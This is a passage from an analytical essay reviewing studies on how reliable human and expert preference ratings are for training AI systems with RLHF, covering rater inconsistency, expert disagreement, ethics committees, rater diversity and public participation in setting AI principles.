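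Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the raters simply weren't paying attention. The first is that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks. The remaining raters handled clear-cut items sensibly, but their ratings still shifted by up to 100 points when items were reworded. This is the better argument, although someone can pass an attention check and still skim a technical request about boron. The second is that the type of conflict in PRISM varied with the content, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain. This argument is weak because the coder used the content to decide the type.

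Another objection is that statisticians already have models of noisy ratings and could extend them. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this, but point out that the standard models assume errors cancel out. A richer model would need to represent errors that depend on the wording or the task, and someone would first have to find those patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that RLHF works well in practice. The faults may be harmless in ordinary use, or people may be testing the trained models with ratings that have the same faults.

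### The form of the question and the state of the rater

Earlier work had suggested that people's judgements depend on how they are asked. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers, as well as direct comparisons of the same answers. The scores and comparisons disagreed in 58% of 500 cases. The conflict is less serious than that figure suggests, because an "equal" in one format and a preference in the other counted as a disagreement, and conflicts were most common between answers of similar quality. Still, people seemed to apply different standards in the two formats. They gave higher scores to more detailed answers, but favoured accuracy when comparing two answers.

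The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues built one system from scores and another from comparisons, using an AI system's judgements because human ones were too expensive, and then had people evaluate both. When people made comparisons, the system built from comparisons led the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the system built from scores led it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the leads were 4 points for the system built from comparisons and 5 for the one built from scores. The models are now very old, but developers still have to choose between scores and comparisons.

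A rater's mood or fatigue might also affect their ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for such effects. They suggest that people who spend long periods labelling distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people in this state, and it changes their probability of making a given choice by δ, the overall probability changes by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift.

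Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These numbers are hypothetical. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from studies of content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of such shifts in people who rate preferences. Their most direct prediction is that raters will favor validating answers more as they see more distressing content, and only companies with records of individual raters can test it. The pilot they propose would compare three public versions of one model on 200 prompts. It could show whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether raters' moods caused any difference in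 style.

### Better checks and better questions

The simplest check is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can identify people who answer at random, but not whether those people had no view or formed a new one each time. They also don't detect a rater who misreads "helpful" the same way every time, or a shift in mood that lasts through both sessions. The check can also count against raters who learn, since someone who finds out what a waiver is between sessions ought to change their answer. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate, as a rater whose true match rate is 80% could easily score between 60% and 95%.

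Having an expert repeat a full review of a research agent's run 15 times would cost $13,320, at $888 per review, and the expert would probably remember the run. Developers could instead turn the ethical decision into a short case and repeat only that, which would cost about $5.55 per repeat if the case takes three minutes. The short case would leave out much of what the expert saw in the full run, so an expert who answers it consistently might still review full runs inconsistently.

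Developers can test for framing effects by randomly giving one wording of an item to half the raters and a paraphrase to the rest. This requires no extra ratings and can reveal a shift in the whole group's ratings, which repeating a single wording would never show. With a handful of experts, however, a difference between the halves may only reflect who was in each. Giving both wordings to the same person avoids this but requires more ratings. Neither design detects a stable misreading that both wordings allow.

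Writing fair paraphrases is also hard. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs, or at most about 14 seconds per pair, which seems far too little. For ethical questions, deciding whether two wordings are equivalent can require taking a side. For example, "reuse de-identified records" and "use patients' records for a purpose they were never told about" both describe option A, but someone who cares about consent will say that the second mentions the most important fact, while someone who doesn't will call it loaded.

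A "no opinion" option deals with non-attitudes directly by letting a rater who has never heard of a waiver say so, but it depends on the rater noticing and admitting that they have no opinion. Paid raters may worry that the answer looks lazy, or may overuse it to finish sooner, so Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers not to penalise it and to watch how often raters choose it. The option does little about constructed preferences, because a rater who has just formed a view sincerely believes they have one.

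Having no opinion is also different from disliking both choices. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and found pairs in which both answers gave harmful advice, such as how to rob a neighbour's house. The original raters had to pick one, so their choice was close to arbitrary. A "both are bad" option would have recorded what they thought. In the dementia study, a rater who objects to both A and B needs a way to say that the agent should drop the study.

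Written reasons can expose a misreading that no consistency check would find. If a rater explains that plan B is "pointless paperwork", developers learn that the rater doesn't know what a waiver is for. But a reason written after the choice may not be why the rater made it. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and explain their choices, and on some trials secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 trials. Some praised the answer they had turned down, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A few may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The texts were also unfamiliar and little depended on them, so an ethicist defending a decision about patients might do better. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, which would at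 least stop them from fitting the criteria to the choice.

Clearer criteria address the misreadings themselves. Yeh and colleagues looked at comparisons on which people disagreed and attributed 29% of the cases to raters using different criteria, 37% to raters setting different thresholds for the same criterion, and only 2% to plain mistakes. Developers could replace the question of which plan is more helpful with separate questions about whether a plan would answer the scientific question, whether patients could be re-identified, and whether it respects what the patients agreed to. Examples of each score would help raters apply similar thresholds.

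But definitions contain vague words too. Researchers can check whether raters interpret an item the same way by interviewing a few of them about how they reached their answers. They can also use differential item functioning analysis, which looks for items that two groups answer differently even though the groups otherwise score alike on what the questionnaire measures. This requires several items on the same subject and enough people in each group, and researchers may have neither for rare ethical questions. Clear criteria also don't help when a rater has no opinion, because the rater can fill in three precise scales as easily as one vague one. Even with clear criteria, someone has to decide how to weigh a small risk of re-identification against the benefit of diagnosing dementia earlier.

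## Do experts agree on ethically difficult cases?

Replacing crowd workers with doctors and members of research ethics committees, who weigh such risks as part of their work, would fix some unreliable ratings. A committee member knows what a waiver is and won't dismiss plan B as pointless paperwork. But experts may disagree as much as anyone about how much a patient's privacy is worth, because knowing the rules doesn't settle that question.

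### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested experts in mental health, where a bad answer can lead to a death. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm. Another factor, "boundaries", covered how clearly the model explains its limits and directs people to professional help. The psychiatrists had a written description of each score and 90 minutes of joint practice.

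The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging over more raters would raise the ICC, but if new psychiatrists disagreed as much as these three, reaching 0.75 would take eight raters for active listening and 32 for boundaries.

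Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which is worse than chance, because the psychiatrists used different parts of the scale. Expert A's average score was 3.82 and Expert C's was 2.13, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But their ICC was positive, which is only possible if the raters' scores tend to rise and fall together, however weakly.

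RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which remove differences in how strictly raters score. If a lenient rater gives two replies 4 and 5 and a strict rater gives them 2 and 3, their scores differ, but both prefer the same reply. These psychiatrists may therefore disagree less when comparing replies than the low ICCs suggest. Comparisons might not help much on boundaries, though, because C saw almost no difference between most of the replies.

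### Clinical outlooks and an unclear scale

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and found three outlooks. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried about replies that are safe but so cold that the person closes the chat and never seeks help. Expert C stressed culture and pointed out that a model has no information about a user's circumstances, so C gave high boundary scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A, by contrast, was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

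Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies and that more training would not remove it. A and C do seem to disagree about what an AI system owes its users, but the scale increased their disagreement. A score of 2 on boundaries meant the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. A reply that recommends a doctor without saying it comes from an AI fits neither description. If the scale had been replaced with two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the recommendation, A and C would probably have agreed almost completely on what each reply contained. Developers could then have seen that the remaining dispute was over whether the disclaimer is necessary.

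However, adding scales doesn't always produce more information. The psychiatrists scored the severity of harm and its likelihood separately, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91. The psychiatrists seem to have based both scores on a single impression of how risky a reply was.

The harm scores also fit the three outlooks less well. On that scale, 5 meant no foreseeable harm. C's average severity score was 4.73, compared with 4.32 for A and 3.94 for B, so by the written definitions C found the replies the least harmful. Jafari and colleagues instead read the high scores as a sign that C saw more harm, and cite them as evidence of a consistently strict outlook. Either C was strict about disclaimers and relaxed about harm, or C reversed the harm scale by mistake, which would account for part of the disagreement.

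The interviews can't establish whether the psychiatrists' different outlooks caused their disagreement. The psychiatrists explained their scores afterwards, and people sometimes make up reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed. Each outlook also belonged to only one psychiatrist, so its effect can't be separated from that person's other traits. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently. The study does show that three qualified experts can disagree badly after training together. It would take many more psychiatrists, including some trained outside the United States, to find out how typical that is.

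### One study, many committees

Research ethics committees are the closest human precedent for judging a research agent's plans. In England, each has up to 18 members, including people from outside medicine, and usually spends about 45 minutes on a study. The national authority sometimes sends the same application to many committees to compare their reviews. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the meeting minutes from two of these exercises. They also analysed a third case, in which a research team submitted a real trial to 12 committees without telling them it was studying their decisions.

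| Study under review | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two committees gave the same verdict | Average share of topics that most committees raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for repeated urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 0.23 |
| Sleeping boxes for newborns who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 0.35 |
| Withholding feeds from premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% | 0.32 |

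A provisional verdict means that the committee wants changes or answers before it decides. The percentages are calculated from the verdict counts. The last column is Trace and Kolstoe's consistency score, the share of the topics a committee discussed that more than half of the committees discussed. Only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5.

Any two of these committees agreed about half the time, as often as two coin flips would match, but the figures don't show how often committees agree in general. Committees might agree on nearly every routine study and split on these three. In the first two exercises, the committees also couldn't question the researchers, and some of the unfavourable verdicts might have been milder if they could. The minutes often didn't make clear why one committee refused a study when another, after a similar discussion, asked for changes.

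The trial on premature babies is more informative because the committees could talk to the researchers. The researchers planned to use opt-out consent, meaning babies would take part unless their parents refused. One committee approved the trial straight away, one rejected it, and ten asked for a written response. After the researchers replied, eight of those ten approved the trial and two rejected it. Nine committees had objected to a sentence telling parents about the benefits of taking part in research, and eight of them accepted a new wording. All three committees that rejected the trial considered opt-out consent ethically invalid, and two considered it inappropriate for any randomised trial. Explanation and redrafting resolved most of the objections, but the committees still disagreed in principle about opt-out consent.

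### The same verdict for different reasons

German committees look far more united. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (2015), Kästner, Behre and colleagues report submitting two studies to 35 committees, all but one of them in Germany. One study screened children with pain for a rare inherited disease. The other tested a treatment on stroke patients, whose condition might affect their ability to consent. No committee objected to either study, but their responses varied. In the children's study, 11 of 19 committees asked for no changes, while seven wanted changes to the consent documents. In the stroke study, eight of 16 wanted such changes. Some committees replied on the day of submission, and one took 130 days.

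This unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committees did not decide independently. A lead committee approved each study before the others saw it. The lead committees asked for 19 changes to one study and 15 to the other, and no later committee asked for more than ten. In each study, two committees accepted an earlier decision without doing their own review. Many of the requested changes were also minor. Of the 65 changes to consent documents, 23 concerned readability or grammar and only two concerned the risks of the intervention.

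Committees can also give the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Suppose two committees refuse a waiver for the dementia study. One thinks the hospital can't prevent re-identification, and the other thinks patients who agreed to heart research never agreed to dementia research. If the research agent then proposes a better way to hide patients' identities, the first committee should approve and the second should refuse again. A developer who recorded only the two refusals would count them as agreement, and a model trained on those records couldn't learn which reason to apply to the next study.

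Committees can disagree just as much when they both approve a study, because the versions they approve may need very different planning. One committee might approve the dementia study only if the hospital writes to every surviving patient and leaves out anyone who objects, while another might approve it as it stands.

The English scores can make committees look more divided, or more united, than they were on the ethics. Many of the topics were small points about information sheets, which individual members may raise or ignore depending on their preferences. In the sleeping-box study, the topics most committees raised included typing errors, grammar and formatting. Trace and Kolstoe also counted any mention of a topic, whether favourable or critical. All 12 committees in the premature-baby trial discussed opt-out consent, so it counted as agreement, although it was the issue that divided them.

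When committees disagree, no one can check which was right. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of research ethics review. Of these, 61 examined variation between committees, but none was a controlled trial of a review procedure. The field also had no agreed standard for judging whether a review was good. A developer who wants to train an AI on the best committees' decisions would first have to choose a standard for judging committees.

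### Agreement about scientific quality

Experts can agree well when they judge scientific answers. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read two AI-written answers with citations, and vote for the better one. For 400 of these votes, a second expert with a closely matched background judged the same pair of answers. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Experts who judged a pair again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time, compared with 68% in the small retest of chatbot ratings.

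If both experts applied the same standards, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier vote. The gap of 12 percentage points between these two rates is therefore a rough measure of lasting differences between people. It was largest in the humanities and social sciences, where experts repeated their own verdicts 96% of the time but matched a colleague's only 78% of the time. In healthcare, the figures were 91% and 87%. Each field contributed only 100 questions, so the ranking of fields is tentative. Experts from different specialties would probably have agreed less than these matched pairs did.

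Peer reviewers agree much less. Bao and colleagues analysed reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took pairs of papers that reviewers had scored differently and checked whether other reviewers' scores ranked the two papers in the same order. The rankings matched 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

A rough conversion allows a comparison with the psychiatrists. If scores follow a bell curve, and a different person scores each item, the chance that two sets of scores put a pair of items in the same order is

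P = 1/2 + arcsin(ICC) / π

An ICC of 0 gives 50% and an ICC of 1 gives 100%. The psychiatrists' ICCs of 0.087 to 0.295 correspond to between 53% and 60%. On the factors where they agreed most, the psychiatrists agreed about as well as peer reviewers do on research papers. Their low agreement therefore seems to have more to do with experts scoring something complicated than with ethics or psychiatry in particular.

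### Scientists' preference for their own kind of idea

In the survey by Bao and colleagues, 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings, each covering one AI-generated hypothesis. The survey can't show how much scientists agree, because each of them rated only hypotheses derived from their own paper, but it does suggest one reason they might disagree.

Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even after controlling for how novel, feasible and likely to be true they thought each one was. The effect was modest. An increase of 0.1 in resemblance, on a score where two texts with the same meaning get about 1, was associated with an increase of 0.13 points in willingness to adopt on a nine-point scale.

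The scientists also rated familiar ideas as more likely to be true. Someone who has spent years on a question may have good grounds for believing their own answer, so this isn't necessarily bias. But a colleague who has spent years on a rival answer will favour that one just as sincerely. The same could easily happen in research ethics. An epidemiologist who has built a career on old hospital records and a lawyer who has represented patients after data leaks both have expertise relevant to the dementia study, but each could favour the answer that is familiar from their own work.

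Highly cited scientists were less willing than their less-cited colleagues to adopt the AI's hypotheses, especially in the social sciences, but the two groups rated the hypotheses' quality about the same. Answers to "Would you pursue this?" seem to have depended more on the rater's own attitude than answers about novelty, feasibility and truth did.

### Why 69% and 61% are not comparable

In biology, the reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on these ratings matched the scientist's preference in 69% of pairs on novelty, 67% on likely truth and 62% on feasibility. Bao and colleagues compare these figures with the 61% agreement between peer reviewers and conclude that the model closes the gap to human consistency. But the model's figures and the reviewers' figure measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judges research as well as a human expert.

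The reward model was given the scientist's own hypotheses and had to predict that particular scientist's choice. Scientists strongly favor ideas that resemble their own, so seeing these hypotheses helped the model considerably. A peer reviewer knows nothing about the other reviewer's ideas and isn't trying to predict their score.

The calculation also understates how consistent peer reviewers are. Bao and colleagues compared, for example, the first reviewer's score for one paper with the first reviewer's score for another, and these reviewers are usually different people. If a harsh reviewer gets the better paper and a generous one gets the worse paper, the worse paper can score higher even though both reviewers judged sensibly. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the figure. In the reward model's test, one scientist scored both hypotheses, so differences in harshness between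 reviewers could not affect the result.

The material also differs. The reviewers scored whole papers, mostly at computing conferences, while the reward model judged single qualities of hypotheses that were usually one to three sentences long. A fair comparison would require a second biologist to read the first one's hypotheses and predict the first one's choices on the same pairs. Nobody knows whether that biologist would beat 69%.

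General-purpose models did worse as judges. Bao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the scientists' rating instructions, and the correlation between the models' scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models gave most hypotheses similar scores, somewhat above the middle of the scale. When Bao and colleagues turned those scores into preferences, the preferences matched the scientists' in only 30% to 55% of pairs, partly because the models often gave both hypotheses the same score. When they asked the models directly which hypothesis was better, the models matched the scientists in 53% to 61% of pairs, but the models' preferences changed when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse.

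OpenAI's o3, the best automated judge that Zhao and colleagues tested on the SciArena votes, picked the expert's choice 65.1% of the time. All the models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### High stakes or missing information

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the topics where safety mattered most. On average, scores differed from the three raters' mean by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. If this pattern held generally, human feedback would be least reliable in the cases where developers need it most.

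In the full results, however, disagreement did not rise steadily with the stakes. Replies about hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement than those about suicide. When Jafari and colleagues grouped the messages by severity, the average difference was 0.55 points for severe cases, 0.50 for moderate ones and 0.51 for mild ones. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

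Missing information could produce the same gap. A psychiatrist would normally ask a suicidal patient about plans, past attempts and who is at home, but here the psychiatrists saw only one invented message and one reply. Expert B said that raters have to picture the person receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." If one psychiatrist pictures a teenager alone at night and another pictures an adult who already has a therapist, they can score a reply differently even if they agree completely about what each patient needs. These details presumably matter more for suicide than for ADHD. Because the stakes are also higher for suicide, the study can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the missing details.

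More information doesn't guarantee agreement either. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American diagnostic manual in which clinicians assessed real patients and kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Peer reviewers often disagree even though they have the whole paper and there is usually little at stake ethically. The premature-baby trial is the best evidence that both explanations are partly right. The researchers' answers persuaded eight hesitant committees, but the three that refused objected to opt-out consent itself.

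A better experiment would vary the stakes and the information separately. Some experts could read a one-paragraph summary of the dementia study, while others read the full file, including the consent form, the security arrangements and the evidence that the study would help patients. Other groups could do the same for a study with little at stake, such as one that reuses old weather records. Each expert would judge a few cases twice, so that researchers could measure how often their answers change. Crowd workers should judge the same cases, because none of these studies compared experts with non-experts on ethical questions, so we don't know how much developers gain by paying for experts.

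If the experts agreed once they had read the full file, developers could improve feedback on research agents fairly cheaply by giving raters more to read. If they still disagreed about the patients' records, extra detail would not produce a single expert answer, and the agent's behaviour would depend on which experts the developers had hired.

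## Whose values do the raters leave out?

Three groups have a stake in how a research agent behaves: the raters whose judgements train it, the users who give it tasks, and those affected by the research, who can include study participants, patients, whole communities and laboratory animals. Whichever experts the developers hire as raters, few will be people whose records, bodies or communities the research uses.

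In the dementia study, the raters might be doctors on contract to an AI company, and the users are the hospital's researchers. The research puts the former heart patients' privacy at risk and may benefit people who develop dementia later. It may also affect the patients' relatives, since some forms of dementia run in families and a parent's record can reveal something about a child's risk.

With a chatbot, the people who use the system, bear the consequences and rate the answers overlap a good deal. Someone who asks for travel advice is the user, bears most of the consequences, and can rate the answer. With a research agent, these groups overlap less. The hospital's researchers gain from a quick result, which favours option A (using the de-identified records straight away), while the privacy risk falls on patients who will never see the plan. Some of those patients have died, and in other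 studies the subjects are mice, so somebody has to judge on their behalf. RLHF does not determine who that should be.

### Who does the rating

Developers have often recruited whichever raters were convenient. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. Almost all relied on crowd workers, and at least 13 relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing examples or evaluating results. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgements still come from a very small pool of people, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. A large pool can also lack diversity. One project attracted over 13,000 volunteers working in 35 languages, but 89.1% of them identified as male and their median age was 26,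 so the pool probably included few heart patients.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which some people gave the same answer very different scores, was an attempt to include a wider range of raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. They then held six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored every reply on a sliding scale.

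Participants broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether it matters that a model reflects their values, with an average of 54 and scores spread widely on both sides. Model rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation may be chance, because even random samples of 100 participants disagreed considerably about the top ten models.

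In a simulation, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues repeatedly drew a small group from the American sample, let it choose its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the population better on average than the representative groups' choices, but suited people who weren't white less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white group and missed the harm to the minority.

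No single model would have pleased most people. When the most popular model in the American sample appeared beside three others, participants preferred it about 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowd workers, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Some later datasets cover more languages or more people. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. But in both datasets, people judged answers written for a user. Neither includes judgments of a plan by the people it would affect, such as the patients in the dementia study.

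### Differences that a census misses

Demographic balance only helps if demographic groups differ in what they value, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes 550 raters who read short scenarios and chose the better of two actions. All the demographic groups recorded favoured actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios, but this result suggests a demographically skewed pool of raters may matter little for some everyday questions.

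In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for disagreement. They had an AI system write 62,612 requests of varying harmfulness, then selected 150, most of them borderline. One hundred Americans scored every selected request from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in scores, far more than the raters' demographic and psychological traits, which explained about 2%, or 7% once the analysis included combinations of traits.

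Raters gave higher harm scores to requests that involved crime, self-harm or harm to children, or that touched on basic rights, and lower scores where the harm was psychological, social or institutional. Reusing hospital records could score high or low, because it touches on a right but harms nobody physically. Raters who had encountered more abuse online tended to see more harm, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to see less.

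Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation lay between requests, but people still differed in ways their traits didn't capture. When GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was given 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions for the other 50 requests were off by 19.6 points on average. The error was 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead, and 23.3 points with a written summary of the person's values. Part of the gain from personal ratings may come from learning how harshly someone scores rather than what they value. The raters' inconsistency also limits how accurate any prediction can be.

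The study covers only English-language requests and American raters, so it can't show how much judgements of harm vary between cultures. Its results suggest that a panel can closely match the census demographically and still leave out important views, because two women of the same age, education and politics may disagree about privacy.

Personalised models can help when users disagree about matters that affect only themselves, but they don't protect absent third parties whose interests conflict with the user's wishes. If an agent learned that a particular researcher cared little about privacy, it would propose option A to that researcher more often, and the patients would bear the risk.

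### What scientists ask for

The users of research agents have started to say what they want. For Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, the AI research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. It found five dimensions of trust:

- validation, or being able to check the work;
- privacy;
- objectivity;
- accountability, so that someone answers for the result;
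- transparency about how the agent reached it.

The interviews also suggested that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how they operate and how developers evaluate them. A correct result may be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it, or if the agent opened confidential files without permission.

The scientists differed on which uses of AI they found acceptable. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*, one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI systems may discuss could obstruct research on political violence or human rights abuses. Others wanted stronger protection for sensitive data about study participants. An agent trained only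 on the political scientist's feedback would probably have different safeguards from one trained only on feedback from those who wanted stronger data protection.

Ai2 describes the study as exploratory, and 17 Americans from an existing network can't represent scientists in general. Ai2 also didn't interview research participants, so its findings on privacy reflect what scientists think participants need, which may differ from what participants want. A scientist who takes privacy seriously might accept Option A if it came with encryption and strict access controls, while a former heart patient might still object because the hospital hadn't asked first.

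### Drawing a fairer panel

One way to widen input is to choose raters as organisers choose a citizens' assembly, by a lottery with quotas, known as sortition. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this to PRISM. They drew a panel of 145 raters whose age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status each came within 10% of the American proportions. In one version, they trained models only on the panel's preferences. In another, they kept everyone's preferences but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn for a panel:

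loss = Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, and πᵢ is the probability of selecting that rater. Because Lᵢ is an average, a rater who made 200 comparisons has no more influence than one with the same πᵢ who made 20. Raters from groups with few members in the pool get a higher πᵢ than raters from groups with many.

Sana and colleagues trained small Llama models and judged them against 75 principles from a representative American panel. The models trained on the panel drawn by lottery ranked first, and the weighted version beat ordinary training on the whole pool. But models trained on PRISM's existing American sample also beat the weighted version, so much of the benefit may come from using any representative sample. The panel drawn by lottery wasn't entirely American, because the lottery could pick anyone in PRISM who met the quotas.

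Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations. A panel can have the right number of women and of people over 65 but no women over 65. A more basic problem for research ethics is that a sample of the public contains few of the people a given study affects. If a disease affects one person in 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 61% chance of including nobody who has it. Developers who want those patients' views have to recruit them deliberately, which makes the sample less representative of the public.

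### Letting the public write the principles

People can help write a constitution, the set of principles that a model learns to follow, instead of rating outputs one by one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* with 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The team kept 275 statements after removing those that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

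*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The selection method offers some protection against this. Polis sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the team scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement. With groups of the sizes in this exercise, about 76% of participants agree overall, but the score is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, well below the effective cutoff of 0.723. The method does not protect a small minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group had taken part in medical studies and all of them opposed a principle that everyone else supported, the principle would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

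Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on a constitution written by the AI company Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, though the public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. People who compared the two models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

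That is an encouraging result for an early chatbot, but it leaves many questions open for research agents. The team had no direct test of whether the model followed its principles. It also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted, as privacy and medical benefit do in the choice between A, B and C. Because the chatbot had no way to report illegal activity, the team removed the suggestion that an AI system should do so. A research agent with access to email could report it, so the public would need to consider that question again.

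OpenAI's later *Collective alignment* (2025) covered more countries. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

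The 80% figure is hard to interpret, because OpenAI chose the prompts and its ranking model had learned from human preference data. The public's role was also advisory. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

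### Discussion before the vote

Participants in these two exercises never debated one another. Huang and colleagues describe Polis as a platform for online deliberation. It lets people raise points that the organisers hadn't thought of, but a participant can't ask why someone else voted no. In a citizens' jury, a small group hears evidence, questions witnesses and discusses the issue before deciding. Kirk and colleagues note that such groups may reach different conclusions from people who answer one at a time, and OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another. Discussion can resolve objections, as it did for most of the committees in the premature-baby trial, but people in groups also tend to conform.

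For the dementia study, a developer could bring together 20 people, including former heart patients and families who live with dementia. They could spend a day questioning the hospital, a privacy lawyer and a dementia researcher, and vote privately before and after. At the $31 an hour that AI trainers typically earn, paying the participants would cost about $5,000, less than the cost of six expert reviews of a single run. Their decision could also guide many similar studies. Comparing the votes would show how far opinions moved, but not whether people had learned something or conformed. Running several juries on the same case would help, because a conclusion that depended on one persuasive member would be unlikely to recur.

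### Benchmarks designed with scientists

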